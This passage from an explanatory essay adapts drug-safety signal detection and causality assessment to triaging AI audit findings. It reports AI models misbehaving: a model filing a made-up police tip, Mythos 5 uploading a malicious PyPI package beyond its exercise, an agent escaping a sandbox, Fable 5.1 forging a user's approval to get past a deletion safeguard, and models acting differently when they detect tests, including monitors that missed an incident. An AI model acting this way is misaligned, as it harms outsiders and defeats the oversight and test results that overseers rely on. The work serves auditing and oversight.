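The 0.5 in the information component deals with this by lowering the ratio for that pair to 1.5 ÷ 0.52, or 2.9. A pair with 500 reports and 10 expected also has a raw ratio of 50, but the adjustment only lowers it to 47.7. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls an estimate toward the value expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. The pull is strongest where there is least evidence. The EBGM does the same but estimates the strength of the pull from the database. The documentation for openEBGM, a package that calculates the EBGM, describes its scores as much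 more stable than raw ratios for small counts.

But shrinkage also weakens real associations when they first appear. With these settings, the IC's lower limit can't rise above zero until a pair has at least three reports. In a CIOMS example involving the drug suprofen and back pain, the lower limit passed zero with the third report, two years after the first. CIOMS noted that the PRR and ROR may highlight some associations sooner, and that the two kinds of measure tend to agree once a pair has about five reports.

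Shrinkage would keep the office assistant's payroll leak from being flagged. Suppose the new model's 2,000 findings include one such leak and the older models' findings include none. The PRR and ROR can't be computed, because they would require dividing by zero. The IC is 1.17, higher than for false completion, but its interval runs from −2.6 to 2.8, so it falls far short of the threshold. A laboratory should therefore use these measures to add findings to the review queue and never to remove a severe one.

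### Adding the denominators

The laboratory in the example can also count its tests: 10,000 runs of the new model and 25,000 of the older ones.

| | New model (10,000 runs) | Older models (25,000 runs) | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False completion | 60 (0.6%) | 150 (0.6%) | 1.0 |
| All other findings | 1,940 (19.4%) | 9,850 (39.4%) | 0.49 |
| All findings | 2,000 (20%) | 10,000 (40%) | 0.5 |

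The new model makes false claims of completion exactly as often as the older ones did. The 95% interval for the ratio of rates is about 0.74 to 1.35, so a modest change in either direction is possible, but a doubling is not plausible. The PRR doubled only because the new model's other failures halved:

PRR = ratio of false-completion rates ÷ ratio of all-finding rates = 1.0 ÷ 0.5 = 2.0

The shares of all failure types must add up to 100%, so an improvement in one type pushes up the shares of the rest. A laboratory that fixed its most common failure could get many alarms about failures that hadn't changed. Missing a real deterioration is more dangerous. If a new model failed twice as often in every category, every PRR would be 1.0 and none of the four measures would raise an alarm.

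Plain rates are therefore better whenever the laboratory knows how many runs it made and the runs are comparable. Anthropic knew the number of runs in its September audit. Comparability requires the same scenarios, investigator and judge for both models, or at least a comparison within each type of scenario. The rates also need the correction for judge errors if the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

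Disproportionality methods are useful when findings arrive without a count of the attempts behind them. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the failures they find, so the outsiders have no reason to report the thousands of attempts that found nothing. Users complain about some bad answers and ignore others. Laboratories, academics and hobbyists might also pool findings from a free tool such as Petri without recording how often each ran it.

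In those cases, the measures cancel out differences in overall attention. If a new model attracts three times as much testing as its predecessor, all its counts should roughly triple, which leaves their shares unchanged. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* about drugs, where differences that affect all of a drug's reports, or all reports of an event, should cancel out. A news story or a special bounty could easily draw extra attention to one failure in one model, and that difference does not cancel out.

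### Tests against known drug reactions

To find out how often these measures are right, researchers need pairs for which they already know the answer. Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, used a reference set of 165 true and 234 false drug-event pairs, based on a systematic literature review and product labels. It covered 181 drugs and four serious events: heart attack, bleeding in the gut, acute liver injury and acute kidney injury. The researchers looked up each pair in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which then held more than 21 million reports, and analysed it in seven ways. These are the results for the reporting odds ratio:

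| Reports or comparison used | True pairs missed (of 165) | False pairs flagged (of 234) |
|---|---|---|
| All reports naming the drug as a suspect | 59 | 17 |
| United States only | 60 | 16 |
| Doctors and pharmacists only | 71 | 14 |
| Serious cases only | 73 | 13 |
| First five years after approval | 99 | 8 |
| Comparison with drugs in the same therapeutic area | 86 | 39 |
| Drugs merely taken at the time also counted | 40 | 88 |

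The basic analysis in the first row caught 64% of the true pairs and left 93% of the false ones unflagged. The information component performed almost identically, missing 60 true pairs and flagging 16 false ones, so the choice of reports mattered far more than the choice of formula.

Of the pairs that the basic analysis flagged, 86% were true, but the reference set contained an unusually large share of true pairs. If only 1% of the pairs in a screen were true, about 8% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. The true pairs were also established reactions, many with decades of reports. A test on emerging problems would be harder and more relevant.

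The five-year row is closest to that situation, and to a laboratory's, because developers replace models within months. An analysis limited to reports from a drug's first five years after approval missed 60% of the true pairs. About half of all pairs had fewer than three reports by then, too few for the researchers to calculate an odds ratio.

Almost 60% of the pairs came out positive in some of the analyses and negative in others. An analyst could therefore try several versions and publish the one that gave the preferred answer. Khouri and colleagues counted how many of the seven versions flagged each pair. The median count was five for true pairs and zero for false ones. For pairs near the threshold, the estimated probability of being true ranged from about 30% to 80%, depending on the count. In five of the seven versions, the size of the ratio no longer helped predict whether a pair was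 true once the count was known.

Most of the versions changed which reports were included, so agreement among them is more informative than agreement among four formulas applied to the same reports. A laboratory could do the same by recalculating a ratio with one investigator model's findings, then with another's, and then with only the findings that a second judge accepted. If the ratio is high only among one investigator's findings, that investigator is a likely cause of the high ratio.

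The size of a disproportionality ratio is a poor guide to the size of the risk. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes two studies that compared the two. One compared reporting odds ratios for 125 adverse effects of six drugs with systematic reviews of the same effects, and found only a weak correlation. The other found a significant correlation with observational studies, but it used 15 reactions that were established well enough that European regulators had already acted on them. A finding with a PRR of 4 may deserve review before one with a PRR of 2, but the priority formula shouldn't count the failure as twice as common or twice as bad.

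### What to compare a model with

Khouri and colleagues got worse results when they compared each drug only with others in its therapeutic area. Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues (2014) had found the opposite in an earlier pilot, *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*. They calculated PRRs for two prostate drugs and two diabetes drugs in EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, comparing each drug first with the whole database and then only with drugs for the same or similar conditions.

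The narrower comparison removed up to 63% of the false signals that came from the patients' illness, such as a symptom of diabetes recorded as a side effect of a diabetes drug. It detected known side effects about as well as the broad comparison, or better, although for metformin it lost one of twelve. When the researchers narrowed the comparison further, to drugs of the same class, it no longer detected any of metformin's known side effects.

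In the pilot, clinical experts sorted the signals for four drugs, focusing on false alarms caused by the disease. The larger test covered four events across many kinds of drug, including anti-inflammatory painkillers, many of which can cause bleeding in the gut. Comparing one such painkiller with the others would hide a danger they share. That may explain why the method missed more true pairs in the larger test, though it doesn't obviously explain why the number of false pairs flagged more than doubled. The larger test deserves more weight as evidence of how the method performs in general, because it covered 399 pairs while the pilot covered only four drugs.

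Laboratories must also choose a comparison group. Comparing a coding agent with other coding agents makes sense, because a chatbot with no tools has few chances to claim falsely that it ran a test. But if all the comparison models come from one developer, their training may have given them the same failure, and the ratio for that failure will be close to 1. For example, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both used an outside compiler to fetch files, so this behavior would be hard to spot by comparing the two. A reasonable practice is to calculate the ratio against both a broad group and a narrow one and look into any large difference between the two ratios.

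The pilot also tested a simpler way to reduce noise by requiring five reports instead of three before raising an alarm. This missed 5% to 20% of the known side effects found with three reports. It also removed 33% to 70% of the unexplained signals, the group that would include any new side effects.

### How the measures go wrong

Fusaroli and colleagues examined many such errors using nearly 40 million VigiBase reports. For example, stroke was reported with insulin 167 times, against 114 expected. People take insulin because they have diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes or high blood sugar as the reason for treatment, stroke was reported with insulin 81 times, against 166 expected. A laboratory that tested its new model mostly on long office tasks and its older ones mostly in conversation could similarly conclude that the new model is more prone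 to false completion, when it was only given more tasks to complete.

Mixing groups can also hide an association. For finasteride, which doctors prescribe mostly to men, the database had 59 reports of breast cancer against 47 expected, too small a difference to count as a signal. Breast cancer is rare in men, and among men alone there were 47 reports against 1 expected. Later registry studies gave conflicting results, so it remained unsettled whether finasteride was the cause. In AI testing, pooling findings from all languages could similarly hide a failure confined to one language.

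Some errors come from mislabeled reports. Lanadelumab, a drug used only to treat the swelling disorder hereditary angioedema, had 1,707 reports of that disorder against 0.6 expected. Some reporters had apparently recorded the reason for treatment as a side effect. An automated red-teaming pipeline could make a similar error if it labeled a finding with the failure the scenario was written to provoke, regardless of what the target did.

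The breadth of a label also affects whether a signal appears, and there is no rule for choosing it. For the cancer therapy tisagenlecleucel, the single term "respiratory tract infection" had 3 reports against 2 expected. A broader group that included pneumonia and sinusitis had 109 against 83, which was enough for a signal. For the psoriasis drug efalizumab, the broad group of nerve disorders showed no clear signal, but one specific disorder had 10 reports against 2 expected. Laboratories that write their own failure categories should therefore count findings at more than one level, such as "deception" and the narrower "false claim of having run a test".

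Filtering by severity before calculating a ratio, to save reviewer time, can hide a real problem. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug known to harm the heart, had 359 reports of heart failure against 152 expected, but among serious reports alone it had 261 against 291 expected. Patients on pembrolizumab are often so ill that their reports count as serious even when the side effect is mild. The filter removes more of the mild reports for other drugs, so heart failure makes up a larger share of their remaining reports. The same distortion could hide problems in a model that the laboratory tests mainly in high-stakes scenarios. It is safer to calculate the ratio on all findings and sort by severity afterwards.

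Confidence intervals don't correct for any of this, because they allow only for chance. They also assume independent reports, so duplicates make them too narrow. Fusaroli and colleagues recommend splitting the data by likely sources of bias and having experts read the cases, but they warn that each split reduces the counts and can create new distortions.

### Adding the quality of the reports

Four of those measures count a detailed report and a one-line report equally, although a few good reports can justify concern even when the ratio is unremarkable. Montelukast, an asthma drug, had 31 reports of sensitivity to light against 37 expected, but the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which analyses VigiBase for the World Health Organization, had identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. In four of those cases the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and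 in two of those four it returned when the patient started again.

The centre later built a scoring method, vigiRank, that takes such evidence into account. The score is a weighted sum of five factors: whether the pair is disproportionately reported, how many of the reports are nearly complete, how many arrived in the last three years, how many include a written account of the case, and how many countries they come from. The weights come from a statistical model fitted to past data. A pair that is disproportionately reported but scores nothing on the other factors gets 0.023, and the highest possible score is 0.34.

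In *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017) reported how the method performed in real use. In 2014, the centre's staff worked down the vigiRank list, assessing only pairs of recently introduced drugs and serious reactions with at most 30 reports. Caster and colleagues compared these with similar pairs assessed between 2009 and 2013, when staff used the information component to choose which pairs to assess.

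| | vigiRank, 2014 | Information component, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| First assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| Sent to experts for in-depth assessment | 18 | 215 |
| Judged to be signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| First assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |

The last row of the table should appeal most to a team short of reviewers. vigiRank also saved a lot of expert time, since experts confirmed a third of the cases it sent them, compared with 9% under the older method.

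The evidence behind those ratios is thin. Six signals in 194 assessments are compatible with a true yield of about 1% to 7%. Staff and working methods changed between the two periods, and the older method used a threshold while vigiRank used a ranked list. These differences may account for part of the gain. The centre was also evaluating its own method. A "signal" here means that its experts decided to publish a warning, which is weaker than proof that the drug caused the reaction. Caster and colleagues called for independent verification.

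vigiRank's design still suits AI findings, which come with full transcripts and can often be reproduced by the laboratory. A score for a group of findings could include the share of reruns in which the failure happened again and, in place of the number of countries, the number of different scenarios and investigators that produced it. The laboratory would have to fit the weights to its own record of confirmed and rejected findings, because there is no reason to expect vigiRank's weights to work for transcripts. Until it has such a record, equal weights are a defensible start.

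### What became of published signals

Screening is now so easy that it produces more signals than anyone follows up. Loke and colleagues searched for studies from 2017 to 2021 that used disproportionality to report new suspected reactions. They found 56 suspected reactions to 24 drugs, and in June 2023 they searched for later research that tested them. The original studies had a median of seven citations, but the search found no study that confirmed any of the 56 reactions. For one, miscarriage with antiviral drugs, a later study of patients found no association between the drugs and poor birth outcomes.

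This is weak evidence that the signals were false, since almost nobody had checked. Some follow-up studies may still have been under way, and the search covered only published research, so it would have missed internal work by regulators or companies. Still, the result shows how easily statistical alarms can outgrow the capacity to investigate them. A follow-up can settle whether a signal is real. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes an early alarm linking statins, the cholesterol drugs, to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. An FDA investigation and later studies of patients found no increased risk.

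A laboratory can avoid the same backlog by limiting alarms to the number its reviewers can check. If they have time to investigate ten patterns before a release, a ranked list cut off at ten is more useful than a threshold that produces sixty. The reviewers should also record their conclusion about each pattern, including the ones they rejected, or someone may raise the same alarm at the next release.

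Poor reporting makes follow-up harder. According to *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), more than 75% of published disproportionality studies left out details that readers needed to understand and reproduce the work, and more than two thirds of authors overinterpreted or misinterpreted their results. The paper sets out reporting rules known as READUS-PV. A panel of 34 experts agreed on 32 recommendations for the body of an article and another 12 for its abstract.

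Authors should name the database and the date they extracted the data, explain every exclusion and grouping, and give the measure and its threshold. They should publish all results with confidence intervals, including those from alternative analyses, and describe any review of individual cases. They must also state that disproportionality alone can't prove causation or measure how often a reaction occurs. The rules cover what authors disclose, so a badly designed study can still follow all of them.

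Most of this applies to a developer that publishes ratios for its models. The developer should name the model versions in the comparison group, the judge and its flagging threshold, and say how many findings it excluded and why. Khouri and colleagues also recommend registering the plan before the analysis. A dated internal note could be enough, if it fixes the comparison group and the failure categories before anyone sees the new model's results.

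### Trying the measures on AI findings

All the error rates above are for medicines, so this evidence doesn't test how well the measures work on AI findings. The measures might do better or worse on failures that an investigator deliberately provoked.

A laboratory could test the four measures on its old audits with little extra work. It would first use the run counts to calculate which failure rates really rose from one model to the next, after correcting for judge errors and checking a sample by hand. It would then calculate the measures from the findings alone and count how many real increases they flag and how many unchanged failures they flag by mistake. Drug researchers had to assemble their list of true and false pairs from the medical literature, but a laboratory already has most of what it needs in its logs. The result would apply most directly to other audits, and less surely to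 user complaints and bug bounties, where people choose what to report.

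## Reporting bias in drug reports and in machine-generated findings

Drug reports also depend on what people choose to report, often for reasons that have little to do with the drug. Epidemiologists have measured several of the resulting biases. Most have a counterpart in automated testing, but because a laboratory logs its own tests, the bias sometimes enters when it chooses what to test.

### Who reports, and when

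Most side effects never reach a database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of reactions that went unreported, and the median was 94%. For serious reactions, the median was lower in some general-practice studies, at 80%, but still 95% in hospitals.

Even when a laboratory logs every run, a failure can go unnoticed because nobody reads the log. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was inventing and performing tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an automated test. On a page about a real unsolved murder, it used a police tip form to report a sighting it had made up. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says the model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling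 in forms. The article quotes Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

Anthropic found the tip, dated July 18, in its own logs on September 28, 72 days later (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Other incidents in the disclosure involved government websites (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026). Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

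Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes a case in New Zealand, where the authorities had received 14 reports of side effects from one brand of thyroid hormone in about 30 years. The manufacturer then changed the tablet's inactive ingredients but not its active ingredient, the media covered patients' complaints, and more than 1,400 reports arrived in 18 months.

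News also affects where laboratories look. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its test agents had broken out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then went back through 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had compromised real organisations, according to McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos. These incidents were real and already in the logs, but a chart of incidents by date of discovery would show a jump caused by the news. Plotting them by the date of the run would avoid this.

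The Weber effect is more doubtful. In 1984, Weber observed that British reports about several anti-inflammatory painkillers rose for about two years after launch and then fell. Hoffman and colleagues (2014) looked for this pattern in FDA reports on 62 newer drugs, and most of the drugs didn't follow it. Cutroneo and colleagues still mention it as a likely reason disproportionality measures work well for drugs on sale for less than five years.

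An internal audit that runs the same sessions on every model has no Weber effect. User complaints and bug bounties may have one, because people probably test a new model hardest in its first weeks. Complaints about two models are therefore safer to compare at the same age, such as the first month after each release.

### Comparisons that hide or invent a difference

Masking occurs when one drug has so many reports of a reaction that the same reaction no longer stands out for other drugs. Fusaroli and colleagues list it among the common errors in disproportionality analysis. It could also happen with AI findings. Suppose leaks of private data make up 20 of a new model's 2,000 findings (1%) and 40 of the 8,000 findings about older models (0.5%), which gives a proportional reporting ratio of 2. If the laboratory adds another old model with 200 leaks among 2,000 findings, the share for older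 models rises to 2.4% and the ratio drops to 0.42, which makes the new model look unusually safe. Comparing the new model with each older model separately avoids the problem.

Insulin appeared to cause strokes because people take it for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. This is confounding by the reason for treatment, and the reason somebody chose a scenario confounds red-teaming findings in the same way. A model tested in more scenarios with an incentive to cheat will produce more findings about cheating, even if it is no more prone to cheating than other models.

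### What the scenario list leaves out

Anthropic chose the proportions of misuse attempts, opportunities for misbehaviour and routine tasks in the September 2026 audit of Mythos 5.1. Doubling the number of fraud scenarios would probably raise the average fraud score even if the model did not change, which is why Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) also acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built.

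Even a comparison between models requires the same test conditions for both. An outside partner, not Anthropic's audit, caught the compiler incident with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The partner had fixed the flaw before it tested Opus 5, so that test cannot show whether Opus 5 would have done the same.

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in its audit:

| Blind spot | Why the audit may miss failures |
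|---|---|
| Realism of scenarios | Invented situations may unfold differently from real ones |
| Realism of sandboxes | Flaws in the imitation computer can tip off the model |
| Very long tasks | Some misbehaviour may appear only after many turns, or after the system has condensed the earlier conversation |
| Several agents | The investigator plays the other agents, which may not reproduce how real ones interact |
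| Other languages | Most sessions are in English |
| After a jailbreak (a trick that gets past safeguards) | The audit mostly checks for misuse, not for subtler changes in behaviour |
| Impossible tasks | Models sometimes look for holes in the sandbox, and few scenarios test this |

Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with its internal discussions. The review identified another gap, thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviours that rare. This is a fair answer for failures that are rare in every situation, but some failures are common in situations nobody thought to test.

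The UK AI Security Institute came across one of these in Mythos 5. It gave the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, as was then standard for the institute's cyber tests, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, 20 runs would have a 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, so finding it depended more on choosing the right scenario than on doing many runs.

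The incidents Anthropic found in its own logs point to the same gap. An evaluation partner had built capture-the-flag exercises that told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had seen no warning of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audit. It had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

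Anthropic already had the transcripts of these incidents and of the false police tip. The cyber exercises were regular pre-release evaluations, and the tip came from a test that had the model make up tasks for itself. A laboratory should therefore triage transcripts from capability tests and routine internal runs as well as those from its red-teaming audit.

### Investigators that return to the same place

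An investigator that learns from its results can create its own publicity bias. Suppose it does 100 runs on each of ten types of scenario. One type produces ten failures and the other nine produce one each, for a total of 19. If the investigator then divides its next 1,000 runs in proportion to those failures, the first type gets about 526 runs and each of the others gets about 53.

If the target's behaviour stays the same, the second round will produce about 57 failures, and the productive type's share of them will rise from 53% to 92%. Anyone who looks only at the findings will think the model has become three times worse and has one dominant problem. The investigator will also have nearly stopped looking for other types.

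This way of searching is sensible for finding more examples of a known problem, but a laboratory can't use the results to estimate rates. It should reserve some runs for a fixed list of scenarios and report those separately. Anthropic's audit does something like this, since each investigator ran every conversation scenario once. But within a session, the investigator can rewind and pursue whatever seems to work.

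Using past incidents as scenarios has a similar drawback. Anthropic starts some audit sessions from real internal sessions, including ones in which a model behaved recklessly. It does this sparingly because the method can tie the audit too closely to one situation and because the new model has to continue a transcript that another model wrote.

### Simulations that look like tests

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how easily a model can tell a Petri audit from real work. A judge model was given pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly, so a rate of 50% would mean the judge did no better than guessing.

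The researchers ran 50 audits on five scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat. Each time, the agent had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test was impossible to pass. The realism win rate was 4.6% when the investigator invented all the materials and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Even with real materials, the judge still identified the test in about two out of three pairs. One set of real transcripts had only 25, from the first author's own coding sessions, and the other had only 30, from mixed sources.

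The added realism didn't significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the error bars were wide. The researchers suggest that some models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain whether a situation is real, and these audits may not have brought the models close to that certainty.

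Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, and the realism win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake genuine conversations for tests when users made harmful requests. This complicates triage because the scenarios that could reveal the most severe failures may also be the hardest to make convincing.

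### What test awareness does to the results

Researchers often look for test awareness in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic revised Petri's scenarios by hand to reduce how often models wrote that they were in a test. It expected this to reduce unspoken awareness too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

Its audit of Mythos 5.2 looked at the model's internal activity instead. This gave the 43% figure cited earlier, which is the share of transcripts in which awareness shaped a concrete choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

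cheema disputes how much this figure reveals. One objection is that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common awareness is. For example, the 43% excludes transcripts in which the model noticed the test but acted no differently. The more serious objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the behaviour, in either direction or size. A model that noticed a test and asked for confirmation before deleting a file could count the same as one that noticed a test and decided not to steal a password. The 43% therefore can't serve as a correction to the audit's failure rates.

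The evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, but saw only modest effects on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found a much larger effect in a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the results tentative.

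OpenAI researchers found a bias in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test made a large difference, improving its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

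These results may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned behaviour, so it revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence. A model that recognises a safety test may behave unusually well, while one that mistakes it for a test of persistence may push past a warning it would respect in real use. Test awareness can therefore cause both missed failures and false alarms. Before giving a severe finding to a reviewer, a laboratory could rerun the test with its purpose stated and again with more realistic materials. If the failure disappears when the purpose is stated, the finding still needs a reviewer, because the model may have misread the original test or may now be behaving well only because it knows what the test measures.

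### Checks on what the pipeline misses

A laboratory that keeps complete logs can search them later, but the search has to cover the right runs. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. The wider search is reassuring about this kind of incident, but it would not have found a failure that left no sign of internet access.

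Regular monitoring can find weaknesses before they cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated checks of recent test logs that found several misconfigured sandboxes. Models had used the flaws but had not compromised any outside system.

Stratified comparison corrects for differences in the mix of tasks each model ran. Suppose two models both fail in 5% of agent tasks and 1% of chats. If agent tasks make up 80% of the new model's runs and 20% of the old one's, their overall failure rates will be 4.2% and 1.8%. Comparing the models separately on agent tasks and on chats removes the difference.

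The September audit had only about two sessions per scenario, so finer groups soon become too small. Splitting can also create new distortions. For example, comparing two models only on runs in which neither detected the test would be unfair, because the model that is better at detecting tests would be left with mostly its plainest scenarios. Groups should depend on things the laboratory set before the run, such as the task or language.

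A laboratory can measure how much its judges and reviewers catch by mixing transcripts with known failures into their queue. To test the investigators as well, it has to give them a model with a known flaw without telling them what it is. If they find 16 of 20 planted flaws, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 94%. The rate for unknown failures is probably lower, because people can only plant flaws they have thought of.

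Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, all of which had the model's weights and training data as well as the ability to talk to it. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal. An automated audit that relies on conversation has access closer to the fourth team's.

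Anthropic tested some new monitors on the original transcripts of its cyber incidents and found that they would have missed the PyPI upload, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. It also rebuilt the situation as a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The 30% rate may therefore be weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

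Using different investigators can reveal failures that one of them would miss, and their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times:

estimated total = (failures found by A × failures found by B) ÷ failures found by both

If investigator A finds 12 distinct failures, investigator B finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is missing. If only 3 are the same, the estimated total is 40 and about 21 are missing. The formula assumes that the investigators search independently. If they tend to find the same failures, the estimate will be too low.

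Shared blind spots are a real concern for Anthropic's September audit, because the investigators were Mythos 5 and a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. Investigators from another developer would probably share fewer of them. Much more computing time and better prompts can also help. Anthropic had checked some of its training environments with older models, which missed loopholes that newer models later exploited, but it has since found that weaker models find more of these loopholes when given both.

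Deployment incidents can check audit findings without relying on anyone's list of scenarios. In one internal session, a safeguard required the user's approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written. The audit separately found the same underlying model slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass approval steps, and the session makes that finding more credible. OpenAI has started directly tracking the gap between tests and real use, according to Hsu and Arnesen.

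Evidence from real use is also incomplete. User complaints have the same biases as drug reports, and many arrive only after the harm. Some dangerous situations rarely occur in ordinary use, so they may not appear in the data at all. Anthropic, for example, thinks its models are unlikely to repeat the cyber incidents when nobody has told them to attack anything. If a failure appears in deployment but not in the audit, the laboratory should write audit scenarios for it. If it appears only in the audit, reviewers should first check whether the scenario was realistic, and then whether real users could plausibly encounter the same situation.

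## Case-by-case assessment of whether the model caused the failure

In the payroll transcript from the office-assistant example, the file went to an outside address, but the simulated user may have asked for that, or the investigator may have written the line that sent it. The reviewer has to decide whether the model caused the failure. Drug assessors face a similar question with every report of a patient who fell ill after taking a medicine. They have to judge whether the medicine was responsible, which they call causality assessment.

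### How drug assessors judge one case

*Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compared ten methods for judging whether a drug caused a reaction, all of which combine the same five questions. Did the reaction begin at a plausible time after the patient took the drug? Had anyone described it with this drug before? Could something else explain it, such as the illness or another medicine? Did it improve when the patient stopped taking the drug? Did it return when the patient took the drug again?

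Stopping the drug is a dechallenge, and giving it again is a rechallenge. Improvement after a dechallenge is fairly weak evidence, because many rashes and headaches clear up anyway. Lack of improvement doesn't rule out the drug either, because some damage is permanent. A reaction that returns on rechallenge is much stronger evidence, but few doctors will knowingly give a patient a drug again if it may have harmed them. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a positive rechallenge in only 0.4% of the 1.48 million cases in the FDA's database for 2024.

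Assessors then have to turn the answers into a verdict. The WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, has six categories:

| Category | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement on stopping and normally a positive rechallenge |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, improvement on stopping; no rechallenge needed |
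| Possible | Reasonable timing, but illness or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, or something else explains the event better |
| Conditional | The assessor is waiting for more information |
| Unassessable | The information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it |

The official guidance leaves much to the assessor's judgement. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, the centre uses these categories for single reports and the Bradford Hill criteria, a separate checklist, for a series of similar cases.

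The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, uses points instead. An assessor answers ten questions, with "unknown" scoring 0:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
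| Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it appear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find the drug in the body at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 |

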